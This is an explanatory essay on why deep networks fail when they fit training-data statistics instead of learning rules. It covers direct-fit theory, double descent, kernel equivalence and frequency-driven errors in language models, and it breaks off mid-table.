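# Predicting how deep networks fail when their behaviour reflects the statistics of their training data

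## What it means to fit the data rather than learn a rule

A deep network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the network to the examples, but nobody writes the steps the finished network uses to recognise a face or continue a sentence. Deep networks run today's chatbots, image generators and protein-structure predictors. They often perform very well, but they also fail in ways that surprise their builders. These failures seem hard to predict partly because much of a network's behaviour follows the statistics of its examples rather than a short rule that a person could read and check. Researchers try to predict them using learning theory, experiments with training data, inspection of networks' internal arithmetic, and records of past failures.

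### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using a large set of adjustable numbers to determine the result. In *Extrapolating from neural network models*, Pastore and Carnini (2020) describe the network's basic unit, the neuron, as a small sum. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer's output is the network's output.

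Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A common measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times x, and one example pairs x = 2 with the answer 6. When w is 2, the output is 4 and the squared error is 4. When w is 2.1, the output is 4.2 and the squared error is 3.24, so the algorithm increases w. A network with billions of weights is trained the same way. In its plain form, the procedure depends only on the error, so weights that encode a general law and weights that encode a patchwork of local adjustments count as equally good if their errors on the examples match.

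A language model's training examples are text, split into words or word fragments called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is large when it assigns a low probability to the token that actually follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two main stages of training. Pretraining on a huge and varied collection of data produces a base model, and post-training adapts that model for a particular use, such as serving as an assistant.

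The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, show the scale of these stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and settings for all of them in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, the other with long documents. In post-training, the model imitated worked answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and practised on problems whose solutions a program could check. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the post-training total as 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure, so nearly all the text that shapes such an assistant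 comes from a collection too large for anyone to read.

Developers and customers can also fine-tune a finished model, that is, train it further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of medical images. Fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour far outside the subject of the new data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) set out to produce such side effects deliberately in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

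### A parabola fitted in two ways

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, use a parabola to illustrate the difference between fitting data and having the rule. The version here uses round numbers so that it is easy to check by hand. Sampling y = x² every 0.1 from −2 to 2 gives 41 pairs of numbers, which are the only data available.

One way to predict y for a new x is to assume the form y = a + bx + cx² and adjust the three parameters to minimize the squared error on the samples. Since the samples contain no noise, the error falls to zero at a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. The 41 pairs are then no longer needed to make predictions.

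The other predictor keeps all 41 pairs and assumes no formula. Given a new x, it finds the two nearest samples and returns the average of their y values.

| x | True value | Fitted parabola | Average of two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.1025 | 1.1025 | 1.105 |
| 1.01 | 1.0201 | 1.0201 | 1.105 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3.805 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 3.805 |

At x = 1.05, the nearest samples are 1.0 and 1.1. Their squares are 1.00 and 1.21, which average to 1.105, only 0.0025 above the true value. The error is small because x is halfway between the two samples. At x = 1.01 the averager still returns 1.105, although the true value is 1.0201. Its worst error between −2 and 2 is 0.195, so someone who tolerates errors of up to 0.2 would pass both predictors on every input in that range. At x = 5 the nearest samples are 1.9 and 2.0, so the averager returns the mean of 3.61 and 4.00, which is 3.805, and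 it would return the same value at x = 50.

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of inputs from which the examples came, here an even spread from −2 to 2. A *rule* is a short, human-readable statement that gives the right output for every input in its domain, such as y = x². A *heuristic* is a partial pattern that gives the right output for some inputs and fails on others, such as averaging the neighbours, if "right" means within 0.2. *Interpolation* is predicting among the samples, such as at 1.05, and *extrapolation* is predicting beyond the region they cover, such as at 5.

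More data improves the averager's predictions only within the range the data covers. Halving the spacing to 0.05 cuts the error halfway between samples by three quarters, but only moves the prediction at x = 5 from 3.805 to about 3.90. Extending the samples to x = 6 would fix the prediction at x = 5 but not at x = 50.

The averager can still be the better predictor. If the curve stopped climbing at x = 2 and stayed at 4, the averager would be off by 0.195 at x = 5 and the parabola by 21. Hasson and colleagues stress that a rule extrapolates only if the process behind the data stays the same outside the sampled region. Their theory of *direct fit* holds that large networks succeed by flexibly fitting dense data, without extracting the rule that generated it.

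Pastore and Carnini trained a network of eight ReLU neurons on points from y = x² between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error was about 0.00005, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.007, and it did about as well on points held back from training. Between 1 and 2 it continued in a straight line and fell increasingly below the parabola. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) examined the fit within the sampled range. A ReLU network can only join straight pieces, so it matches a curve exactly only at the isolated points where the two cross. When they gave a small network of fixed size 150 training points instead of 5, its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends it used rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data had mostly improved their placement.

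The straight line outside the data isn't specific to one training run. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin once the input leaves the training range. It also reports that such networks extrapolate well when the true function is linear. Pastore and Carnini got much better results between 1 and 2 by supplying x² as a second input, but this meant that a person gave the network the missing part of the rule. These are tiny networks with one input, and a large language model might contain something closer to a rule for some tasks. Still, they show that a very small error among the samples is no evidence that a network has learned a rule.

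With one input, it is easy to see whether a point lies among the samples, but with thousands the question is disputed. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every example. (For the parabola's x values, that is the stretch from −2 to 2.) They argue that this almost never happens in datasets with more than 100 dimensions. This is plausible because, given 1,000 examples, each with 1,000 independently varying measurements, a new example will on average fall outside the range of the earlier ones on about two measurements, and one is enough to put it outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in the network's last layer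 before the output, most test examples did fall within the hull of the training examples. How close they were to the training examples also tracked accuracy better than whether they fell inside the hull. The looser sense of interpolation, lying among or near the examples, therefore seems more useful for predicting errors, but there is no settled way to measure nearness for a language model.

### Explanations and failure modes

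Suppose someone queries the averager a thousand times between −2 and 2 and concludes that it squares numbers. This matches its outputs to within 0.2. It is a *descriptive explanation*, which reproduces behaviour without claiming to show how the system works inside. A *mechanistic explanation* describes the computation itself, which here is to look up the two nearest samples and average them. Both explanations fit all thousand queries, but only the mechanistic one gives the correct prediction of 3.805 at x = 5.

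A radiologist finds the L1 vertebra on a scan by following the spine down to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. Elton and colleagues trained networks to find L1, and the networks proved brittle. In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) suspects that they did something like picking the bright object just above the kidneys. That would be a *shortcut*, a feature that coincides with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The brittleness is decent evidence that the networks had not learned the radiologist's rule, but much weaker evidence that they used this particular shortcut.

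The same gap appears whenever testing covers only some inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. This difference matters for prediction because every test set is finite, and models that agree on the tested inputs may differ on others. Models that agreed on every possible input would also fail on the same ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes this point formally for AI systems that choose actions. Observations from one domain may fit several internal models of the world, and those models may lead to different choices elsewhere. If the system reliably picks what is best by its own internal model, the observations can sometimes rule out particular choices,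 even when they cannot identify the one it will make.

Examining a network's internals does not necessarily explain its behaviour fully either. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can identify a real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A large network may have many mechanisms, unlike the averager, which has one.

A *failure mode* is a recurring kind of error with a common trigger or cause, as distinct from a single wrong output. The averager's answer at x = 5 is a single error. Its failure mode is returning 3.805 for everything beyond the last sample, which covers x = 3, x = 50 and, by symmetry, x = −5. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for language models in *ProbeLLM*, and stress that a failure mode concerns how the model goes wrong, which the topic of the question may not reveal. If a model misses ten algebra questions, six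 because it drops a minus sign and four because it misreads the question, the errors share a topic but belong to two failure modes. Their method groups errors by the question together with a description of the mistake, then compares failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model got right, to find where the failure stops. With a tolerance of 0.2, the averager's failure stops almost exactly at x = 2.

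### Four meanings of "predicting failure"

A claim that someone can or cannot predict a network's failures may concern what kind of failure will occur, which inputs will trigger it, how often it will happen, or whether anyone can trace its cause afterwards. All four questions are easy to answer for the averager, whose mechanism can be described in one sentence, but for a deep network, answering one does not answer the others, so each needs its own evidence.

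Predicting the kind of failure means naming it before anyone has observed it, so the relevant evidence is a record of forecasts. Ye and colleagues collected such forecasts by asking machine-learning researchers to read fine-tuning data and pick the behaviour it would induce, and the researchers barely beat guessing. A benchmark score cannot replace this evidence, because whoever wrote the benchmark had already decided which errors to look for.

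How often a system fails is easy to confuse with which inputs make it fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog. Predicting the performance of two others requires knowing both, and the last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows only the average cannot judge whether to take the car on a particular night. Evidence about which inputs trigger failure has to come from predicting individual cases and comparing each prediction with what the system then did.

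How often a network fails depends on the inputs it receives as well as on the network itself. If new inputs are spread evenly from −2.5 to 2.5, the averager fails on about 20 per cent of them. If they are spread evenly from −10 to 10, it fails on about 80 per cent, although the mechanism and the failure mode are the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably indicate usefulness or risk in practice. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one query can produce different answers on different tries. The quantity to estimate is then an *elicitation probability*, the probability that a given query produces a specified behaviour. A rare behaviour may take a great many tries to appear.

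After a network fails, an investigator might look for the cause by altering a component, or retraining the network without certain examples, and seeing whether the failure goes away. Finding the cause can guide a repair, but it is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. A good explanation the next day leaves open whether anyone could have known beforehand that the delivery would fail.

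## The theory that networks interpolate between examples

The averager from the parabola example has no rule for squares, and it fails outside the range of its samples. Hasson and colleagues proposed that large networks and brains succeed and fail in much the same way. If they are right, we should not expect to find a compact rule inside a network, and its errors should be concentrated where training data is sparse. Elton went further and concluded that deep networks are inherently hard to interpret and cannot extrapolate. The experiments behind the theory are solid, but they don't fully support Elton's conclusions.

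### Direct fit, step by step

The argument starts with *over-parameterised* models, which have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Hasson and colleagues argue that such a model can *overfit* but does not have to, whereas statistics textbooks warn that it will. An overfitted model matches chance details of its training examples and predicts badly on new ones. Training can include *regularisation*, which is any method that discourages erratic fits, such as a penalty on large weights. With regularisation, an over-parameterised model's predictions can vary smoothly between its examples.

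A smooth fit is good enough when the training examples cover most inputs of interest. If there are millions of examples from the full variety of everyday conditions, nearly every new input has close neighbours among them, and local averaging gives good answers. A few examples from a narrow range leave most inputs of interest outside that range, where a network would need to have learned the underlying rule to give good answers. On this theory, more data widens the *interpolation zone*, the region the examples span, until few inputs fall outside it, but doesn't enable the network to extrapolate.

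Hasson and colleagues demonstrated interpolation with a sine curve. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points between −5 and 5, then tested it on points between −15 and 15. The network predicted as well as the true formula inside the training range but poorly outside it. They then changed the data so that they followed the sine curve only between −5 and 5 and a random walk elsewhere. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the same kind of network predicted new points well throughout, whereas the sine formula would have failed on two thirds of the range.

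They conclude that the network never extracted a rule, and that anything resembling a sine inside it is a by-product of the data. The demonstration doesn't quite establish this, because the network's failure beyond 5 shows that it hadn't learned a sine function that holds everywhere, but doesn't show what it computed between −5 and 5.

The theory's main real-world example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It turns each photograph, made up of 145,200 numbers, into a point in a 128-dimensional space. Training moves the points for photographs of the same person closer together and the points for different people further apart. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, FaceNet could tell apart people who were not in its training set, with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy on common benchmarks.

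Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network, trained on Western faces with East Asian faces left out, would recognise East Asian faces poorly. The architecture and training procedure would be unchanged, but the interpolation zone would be smaller. They also predict that training on about 5,000 people, roughly the number a person knows, would make the network's performance more human-like. They didn't run either experiment. The missing-group case illustrates how the theory can be used to predict which inputs will cause trouble before anyone tests them, though not which two people the network will confuse. Such predictions require knowing what is missing from the training data, which is much easier when it is a group of faces than when the data is trillions of tokens of text.

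### Fitting noise and still predicting well

The theory depends on networks being able to fit all their training examples without losing the ability to predict new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known evidence that networks can fit all their examples, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Then they trained standard image networks without changing the settings. The results below are for training without explicit regularisation.

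| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | True | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | Random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

With ten classes, guessing is correct 10 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels. A perfect score on the training images therefore does not show that a network has learned anything general.

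This doesn't show that networks merely memorise true labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, but still learned the remaining pattern, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as more labels were randomised. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks trained on entirely random labels learn properties of the images themselves, which sometimes helps when they later train on real labels.

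A model can fit its training data exactly and still predict new data well. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured how error on new data changes as a model grows. In one experiment, they fitted models with more and more random features to 10,000 handwritten digits. The error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict, peaking at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every digit exactly. With more features it fell again, to below its earlier minimum, in a pattern called *double descent*.

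They explain that at the peak, the model has barely enough features to fit every point exactly, and doing so requires extreme coefficients. With many more features, there are many exact fits, and the training procedure selects one with small coefficients, which tends to be smooth. On a toy problem with ten points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut a measure of coefficient size from about 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

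A simpler method can fit its training examples exactly and still predict well, without learning any rule. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) describes a refinement of the averager that takes a weighted average of the nearest examples, where an example's weight grows without limit as the query approaches it. The prediction therefore passes through every noisy example in a narrow spike, and everywhere else the neighbours average out the noise. For a broad class of problems, the method's predictions get arbitrarily close to the best possible with enough data. Beyond the data, they settle to a constant. Its mistakes also follow a recognisable pattern, with a small region of wrong answers around each mislabelled example.

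Mitra estimates that the interpolation method needs about a million examples to reach 90 per cent accuracy on a problem that varies along 10 independent dimensions, and 100 billion for 20 dimensions. A network could work this way on photographs only if they varied along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Mitra thinks natural images may well do so, but leaves open whether deep networks share the method's guarantees.

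Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorising is necessary. Here, a training procedure memorises an example's label if the trained model gives that label but a model trained without the example probably wouldn't. Many datasets have a *long tail* of rare cases. Suppose a collection of bird photographs has one picture of each of 1,000 rare plumages, and each plumage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the next photograph. Together, these plumages make up 1 per cent of new photographs. A procedure that treats all these single examples as noise may get most of that 1 per cent wrong.

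But a one-off example may also be a mistake. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) points out that a network is likely to memorise useless or mislabelled examples from the tail along with the valuable ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical result carries over to typical datasets. Where it does, it bears directly on failures, because the answer for a whole class of rare inputs may depend on a single example, and no summary of the network's general behaviour would reveal that.

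These results leave a gap in the theory of why networks generalise. Classical learning theory guarantees that a model's error on new data will be close to its training error if the class of available models is limited enough, but networks that can fit random labels don't belong to such a class. Newer accounts, including that of Belkin and colleagues, explain generalisation by the simplicity of the particular fit that training selects. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to good predictions, and that what counts as simple depends on how one writes the model down. If they're right, a smooth fit predicts well only when the world is smooth in the same way, which someone has to check case by case.

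### A trained network as a sum over its examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gave the interpolation view its most precise form. A *kernel machine* stores its training examples and answers a query by adding up their contributions, weighted by a similarity measure called the kernel. Gradient descent is the training procedure described earlier. Domingos proved that, in the limit of very small adjustments, the output of the trained network for a query x is

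y(x) = b(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The term b(x) is the untrained network's output. The factor aᵢ(x) reflects how strongly example i's error pushed on the output during training. The similarity measure, the *path kernel*, is

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt.

Here ∇y(x) lists, for each weight, how much the output for x would change if that weight rose slightly. The dot multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the integral accumulates this sum over training. Two inputs are similar by this measure if their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

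The one-weight network from the earlier example illustrates the formula. It outputs w times x, starts at w = 2, and has one training example, x = 2 with answer 6. Raising w slightly changes the output for x = 2 by twice the increase in w and the output for x = 5 by five times the increase, so the dot product for the pair is 10. If a training step raises w to 2.08, the output for x = 5 goes from 10 to 10.4, although x = 5 isn't in the data. When training ends at w = 3, the output for x = 5 is 15, of which b(x) contributes 10 and the single training example contributes 5.

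The formula shows that training examples enter the prediction through a weighted sum, but it doesn't follow that the prediction fails far from them, because similarity in the path kernel isn't nearness in the input. Domingos takes the theorem to explain why networks are brittle, since kernel machines generally get worse as a query moves away from the nearest example. But the one-weight network is a kernel machine in the theorem's sense, and if the true relation is y = 3x, it is right at x = 50 and everywhere else. Domingos makes a related point about a sine wave, whose peaks can count as close however far apart they are.

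The theorem has other limits, some of which Domingos states. In an ordinary kernel machine the factors aᵢ and b are fixed numbers, but here they vary with the query. The proof covers plain gradient descent and the version that uses random subsets of the data, and leaves other variants open. Domingos considered very small steps a good approximation to practice, but Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) measured the discrepancy in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* and found that real training steps depart enough from the smooth path to introduce significant error. They derived an exact version for classifiers trained in finite steps, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input. One of their networks also made highly confident predictions far from any training point, so users can't rely on confidence to fall as inputs get further from the training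 data.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested the brittleness claim. They trained a network on 10,000 outlines of shapes to fill in the interior. A short method does this exactly, by going along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every boundary crossing. The network scored 99.80 per cent on a measure of overlap between its answer and the true shape, and it did well on some tricky new outlines. On a more complicated one the score fell to 51 per cent. They read this as support for Domingos. The failure does show that the network hadn't learned the exact method, but they trained it with an optimiser the theorem doesn't cover, and a small network they trained by plain gradient descent on a simpler version of the task got all 2,016 possible inputs right.

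The larger difficulty in predicting failures is practical, because the kernel depends on the path the weights took and so doesn't exist until the network is trained. Even then, it may be unreadable. Courtois and colleagues could interpret the kernel for inputs with two coordinates. For inputs with 64 coordinates, only two of them non-zero, they found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes.

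### From double descent to uninterpretable networks

Elton takes double descent as evidence that modern networks fit every training point. He argues that they fit the points directly and almost piecewise, so their computations are local, much like looking up neighbours. He concludes that networks don't extract high-level rules, and that a few readable rules which reproduce a network's outputs don't describe its mechanism. He adds that an accurate description of the mechanism would be messy because real data is messy, and that a system that only interpolates has "no hope" of extrapolating.

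The theory assumes that networks fit every training point, which is true of many image classifiers but doubtful elsewhere. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion parameters. Many networks used on ImageNet have fewer, and Belkin and colleagues consider the classical picture more appropriate for them. Parameter count is only a rough guide, however, because Zhang and colleagues' network fitted many random ImageNet labels. Language models in pretraining are even further from an exact fit. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no model can predict every next token with certainty.

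Elton infers that a network that fits every training point works locally, but "interpolation" has two meanings here. In the double-descent literature it means passing exactly through the training points, while in the direct-fit theory it means predicting from nearby examples. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing similar senses. An exact fit need not be local, since the fitted parabola from the earlier example passes through all its samples and is also the rule. Belkin and colleagues found double descent in models as different as random-feature models and collections of decision trees, so it is weak evidence for any one mechanism. Their own explanation is that training selects the smoothest available fit, and smoothness is a property of the whole curve. There is also some dispute about double descent itself. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention work by Curth and others in which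 measuring model size differently restores the textbook curve for several methods, although that work didn't address deep networks.

A system that computes locally can still be easy to interpret, as the averager shows. Domingos starts from much the same picture as Elton but concludes the opposite, that knowing a network is a kernel machine makes it much easier to interpret. Both could be right, because the formula is easy to state but the similarity measure inside it is hard to interpret. On this view, a deep network is obscure because nobody knows which inputs it treats as alike.

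Elton has better evidence than double descent that deep networks are hard to understand. Even heavily compressed networks need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet, which suggests that the task has no solution short enough for a person to read. In work on detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, training runs that differed only in their random starting weights produced equally accurate networks with different visual explanations. The networks may have worked differently, or the explanation method may have been unreliable, and Elton gives reasons to doubt such methods in general.

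The parabola and sine demonstrations support the conclusion about extrapolation, as do failures like that of the shape-filling network. Double descent doesn't support it, because Belkin and colleagues measured error on new examples from the same datasets, not on inputs from elsewhere. The demonstrations and failures justify expecting trouble outside the training range, and perhaps the warning light Elton recommends for unfamiliar inputs, but they don't justify the claim that there is "no hope".

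### What counts as extrapolation

Whether networks extrapolate also depends on how the boundary of the training examples is defined. Under the convex-hull definition, nearly every new photograph counts as extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason that, in high dimensions, almost all the volume of a region lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99 per cent of the volume lies in the outer 5 per cent of the radius. New points therefore tend to fall just outside the region around the old ones, even when both come from the same source.

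Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. For a new point to fall inside the hull, the number of examples has to exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which for 100 dimensions is about 11 trillion. Having data that follows a simple curve doesn't help if the curve winds through many dimensions. They also examined a layer of a trained image network that represents each picture by 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 the figure was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent.

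They conclude that today's networks extrapolate constantly, and often very well. Taken literally, this refutes the claim that networks can't extrapolate. Defenders of direct fit can reply that they never defined interpolation as staying inside the hull. Hasson and colleagues write of interpolating over the features that matter for a task, and a new photograph of a familiar kind of face is an easy case whether or not its pixels put it outside the hull. Other work on the hull gives this reply some support. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull test "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than examples, since almost every new point fails it. *Over-parameterization: A Necessary Condition for Models that Extrapolate* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull, but only to a limited extent.

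Answering the geometric objection with a looser notion of nearness seems right, but if the interpolation zone is defined as wherever the network does well, the theory can't be wrong and can't predict anything. To forecast failures, someone has to measure nearness before seeing the results, using features that the network relies on. The missing-group case meets that standard, because anyone can check whether a face belongs to the group.

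### Theorems that were not in the data

In 2020 Hasson and colleagues wrote that the human capacity to develop mathematical and logical systems seemed out of reach for direct-fit models. Six years later, AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory (Scott Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*). These proofs did not exist before, so no training set contained them. The strong claim that networks can't go beyond their data is therefore false if it means that they can't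 produce new correct results.

Defenders of the theory reply that each step of a new proof may resemble something in the training data even if the whole proof does not. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) offers some support, arguing that models can combine memorised rare examples in new ways. Defenders also note that models now train on many problems with checkable answers, which on the direct-fit view widens the interpolation zone. Finally, they credit the system around the network as well as the network itself. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof came on the third day of a run, so there was time for many failed attempts, and a proof checker can confirm the one that works.

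The point about failed attempts is the most useful for predicting errors. A system can settle a conjecture by succeeding once in 10,000 tries, but a user who asks a single question gets only one. The theorems are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the same model is on an ordinary query. The reply about familiar steps is also plausible, but it makes the theory much less informative. If recombining known steps counts as interpolation, a network that "only interpolates" may still solve problems unlike any in its data, so a problem's unfamiliarity no longer implies that the network will fail on it.

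### Statistics without nearest neighbours

Recent theory still explains performance by the statistics of the data, but without a fixed notion of similarity. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) try to predict how quickly a language model's error falls as its training text grows. They use two measurements of the text, how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer (γ) and how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance (β).

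The reasoning is that distant tokens help only if the model has seen enough text to detect their weak correlations above the noise. More text lets it use longer contexts, and longer contexts reduce the uncertainty. It follows that the reducible error, the part that more data can remove, shrinks in proportion to P^(−γ/2β), where P is the number of training tokens. For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, γ is 0.34 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of about 0.19. Ten times as much text should remove about 36 per cent of the reducible error. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is about 0.14 and the reduction about 28 per cent. These predictions closely matched the results for small language models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch.

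The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to hold for deep networks, because these networks learn useful features of language during training, but to fail for kernel methods, which would need far too many examples as contexts lengthen. This counts against the view that a language model simply averages over a very large memory, but it is compatible with Domingos's formula, whose kernel changes as the network learns. The theory predicts error averaged over all tokens, so a model can follow the predicted curve closely and still do badly on a particular rare name or construction.

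## Tests of how training frequencies predict errors

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a language model's average error, and other researchers have tried to make narrower predictions. They work out what was most common in a model's training data, predict which group of inputs it should do worse on, and then test it. Most of these predictions have been correct, although the performance gaps are smaller in newer models. The predictions are much less useful for telling whether a model will get a particular input wrong.

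### Predictions from next-word prediction

Language models are pretrained to continue internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that this should affect performance even on tasks that seem unrelated to it, such as reversing a list of words. They expected accuracy to depend on three probabilities: how often the task appears in internet text (*task probability*), how likely the right answer is as a piece of text (*output probability*), and how likely the question is as a piece of text (*input probability*).

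They derived this from Bayes' rule. Given an input, a model that predicts text favours the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the candidate is as text. A trained network only estimates the fit, so it gives wrong candidates a little weight, and a common wrong answer can beat a rare right one even when a task has only one right answer. If the estimates were exact, every wrong candidate for such a task would score zero on fit, and how common it was wouldn't matter. The estimates should be worse for tasks that were rare in training, so task probability should matter too. McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter less, because networks usually cope with new inputs to a familiar task. The exception should be questions whose answers can't be worked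 out from the wording, such as when a person was born.

They tested these predictions with 11 tasks on five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They expected some tasks and examples to be harder than others for a language model, but didn't claim that any were impossible.

### Decoding one word

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rot-13 version of a sentence in which some names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded the phrase as "were changed for security reasons".

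| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher letter | p | u | n | a | g | r | q |
| 13 places back | c | h | a | n | t | e | d |
| GPT-4's answer | c | h | a | n | g | e | d |

Invented numbers show how the formula can produce this error. Suppose "changed" is 100 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence, and the model estimates the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.05. If we set the commonness of "chanted" to 1, it scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "changed" scores 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the model picks "changed". A model that is better at the cipher might estimate the fit of "changed" at 0.001. "Changed" would then score 0.1, and the model would correctly pick "chanted". The bias towards common text should therefore weaken as models get better at a task, but persist as long as they make some errors.

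In the main test, the messages were news sentences, the same sentences with some words swapped for unlikely ones, and shuffled versions of the swapped sentences. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" after swapping and shuffling. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones, although the procedure is the same for both. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the answer was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it was not.

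Shuffling also breaks the grammar, which might have caused these gaps instead of the rare wording. McCoy and colleagues addressed this in a separate test, which included the "chanted" sentence, by changing one word of a likely sentence to an unlikely but grammatical one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned the more common sentence more often than the correct one.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

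A model might fail at a rare task because the task is hard, so McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differ in frequency but require about the same work. Most of their pairs appear below.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |
| Form an acronym | First letter of each word | Second letter of each word |
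| Apply a function | (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | (7/5)x + 31 |
| Encode in Pig Latin | Add "ay" to each word | Add "uv" to each word |

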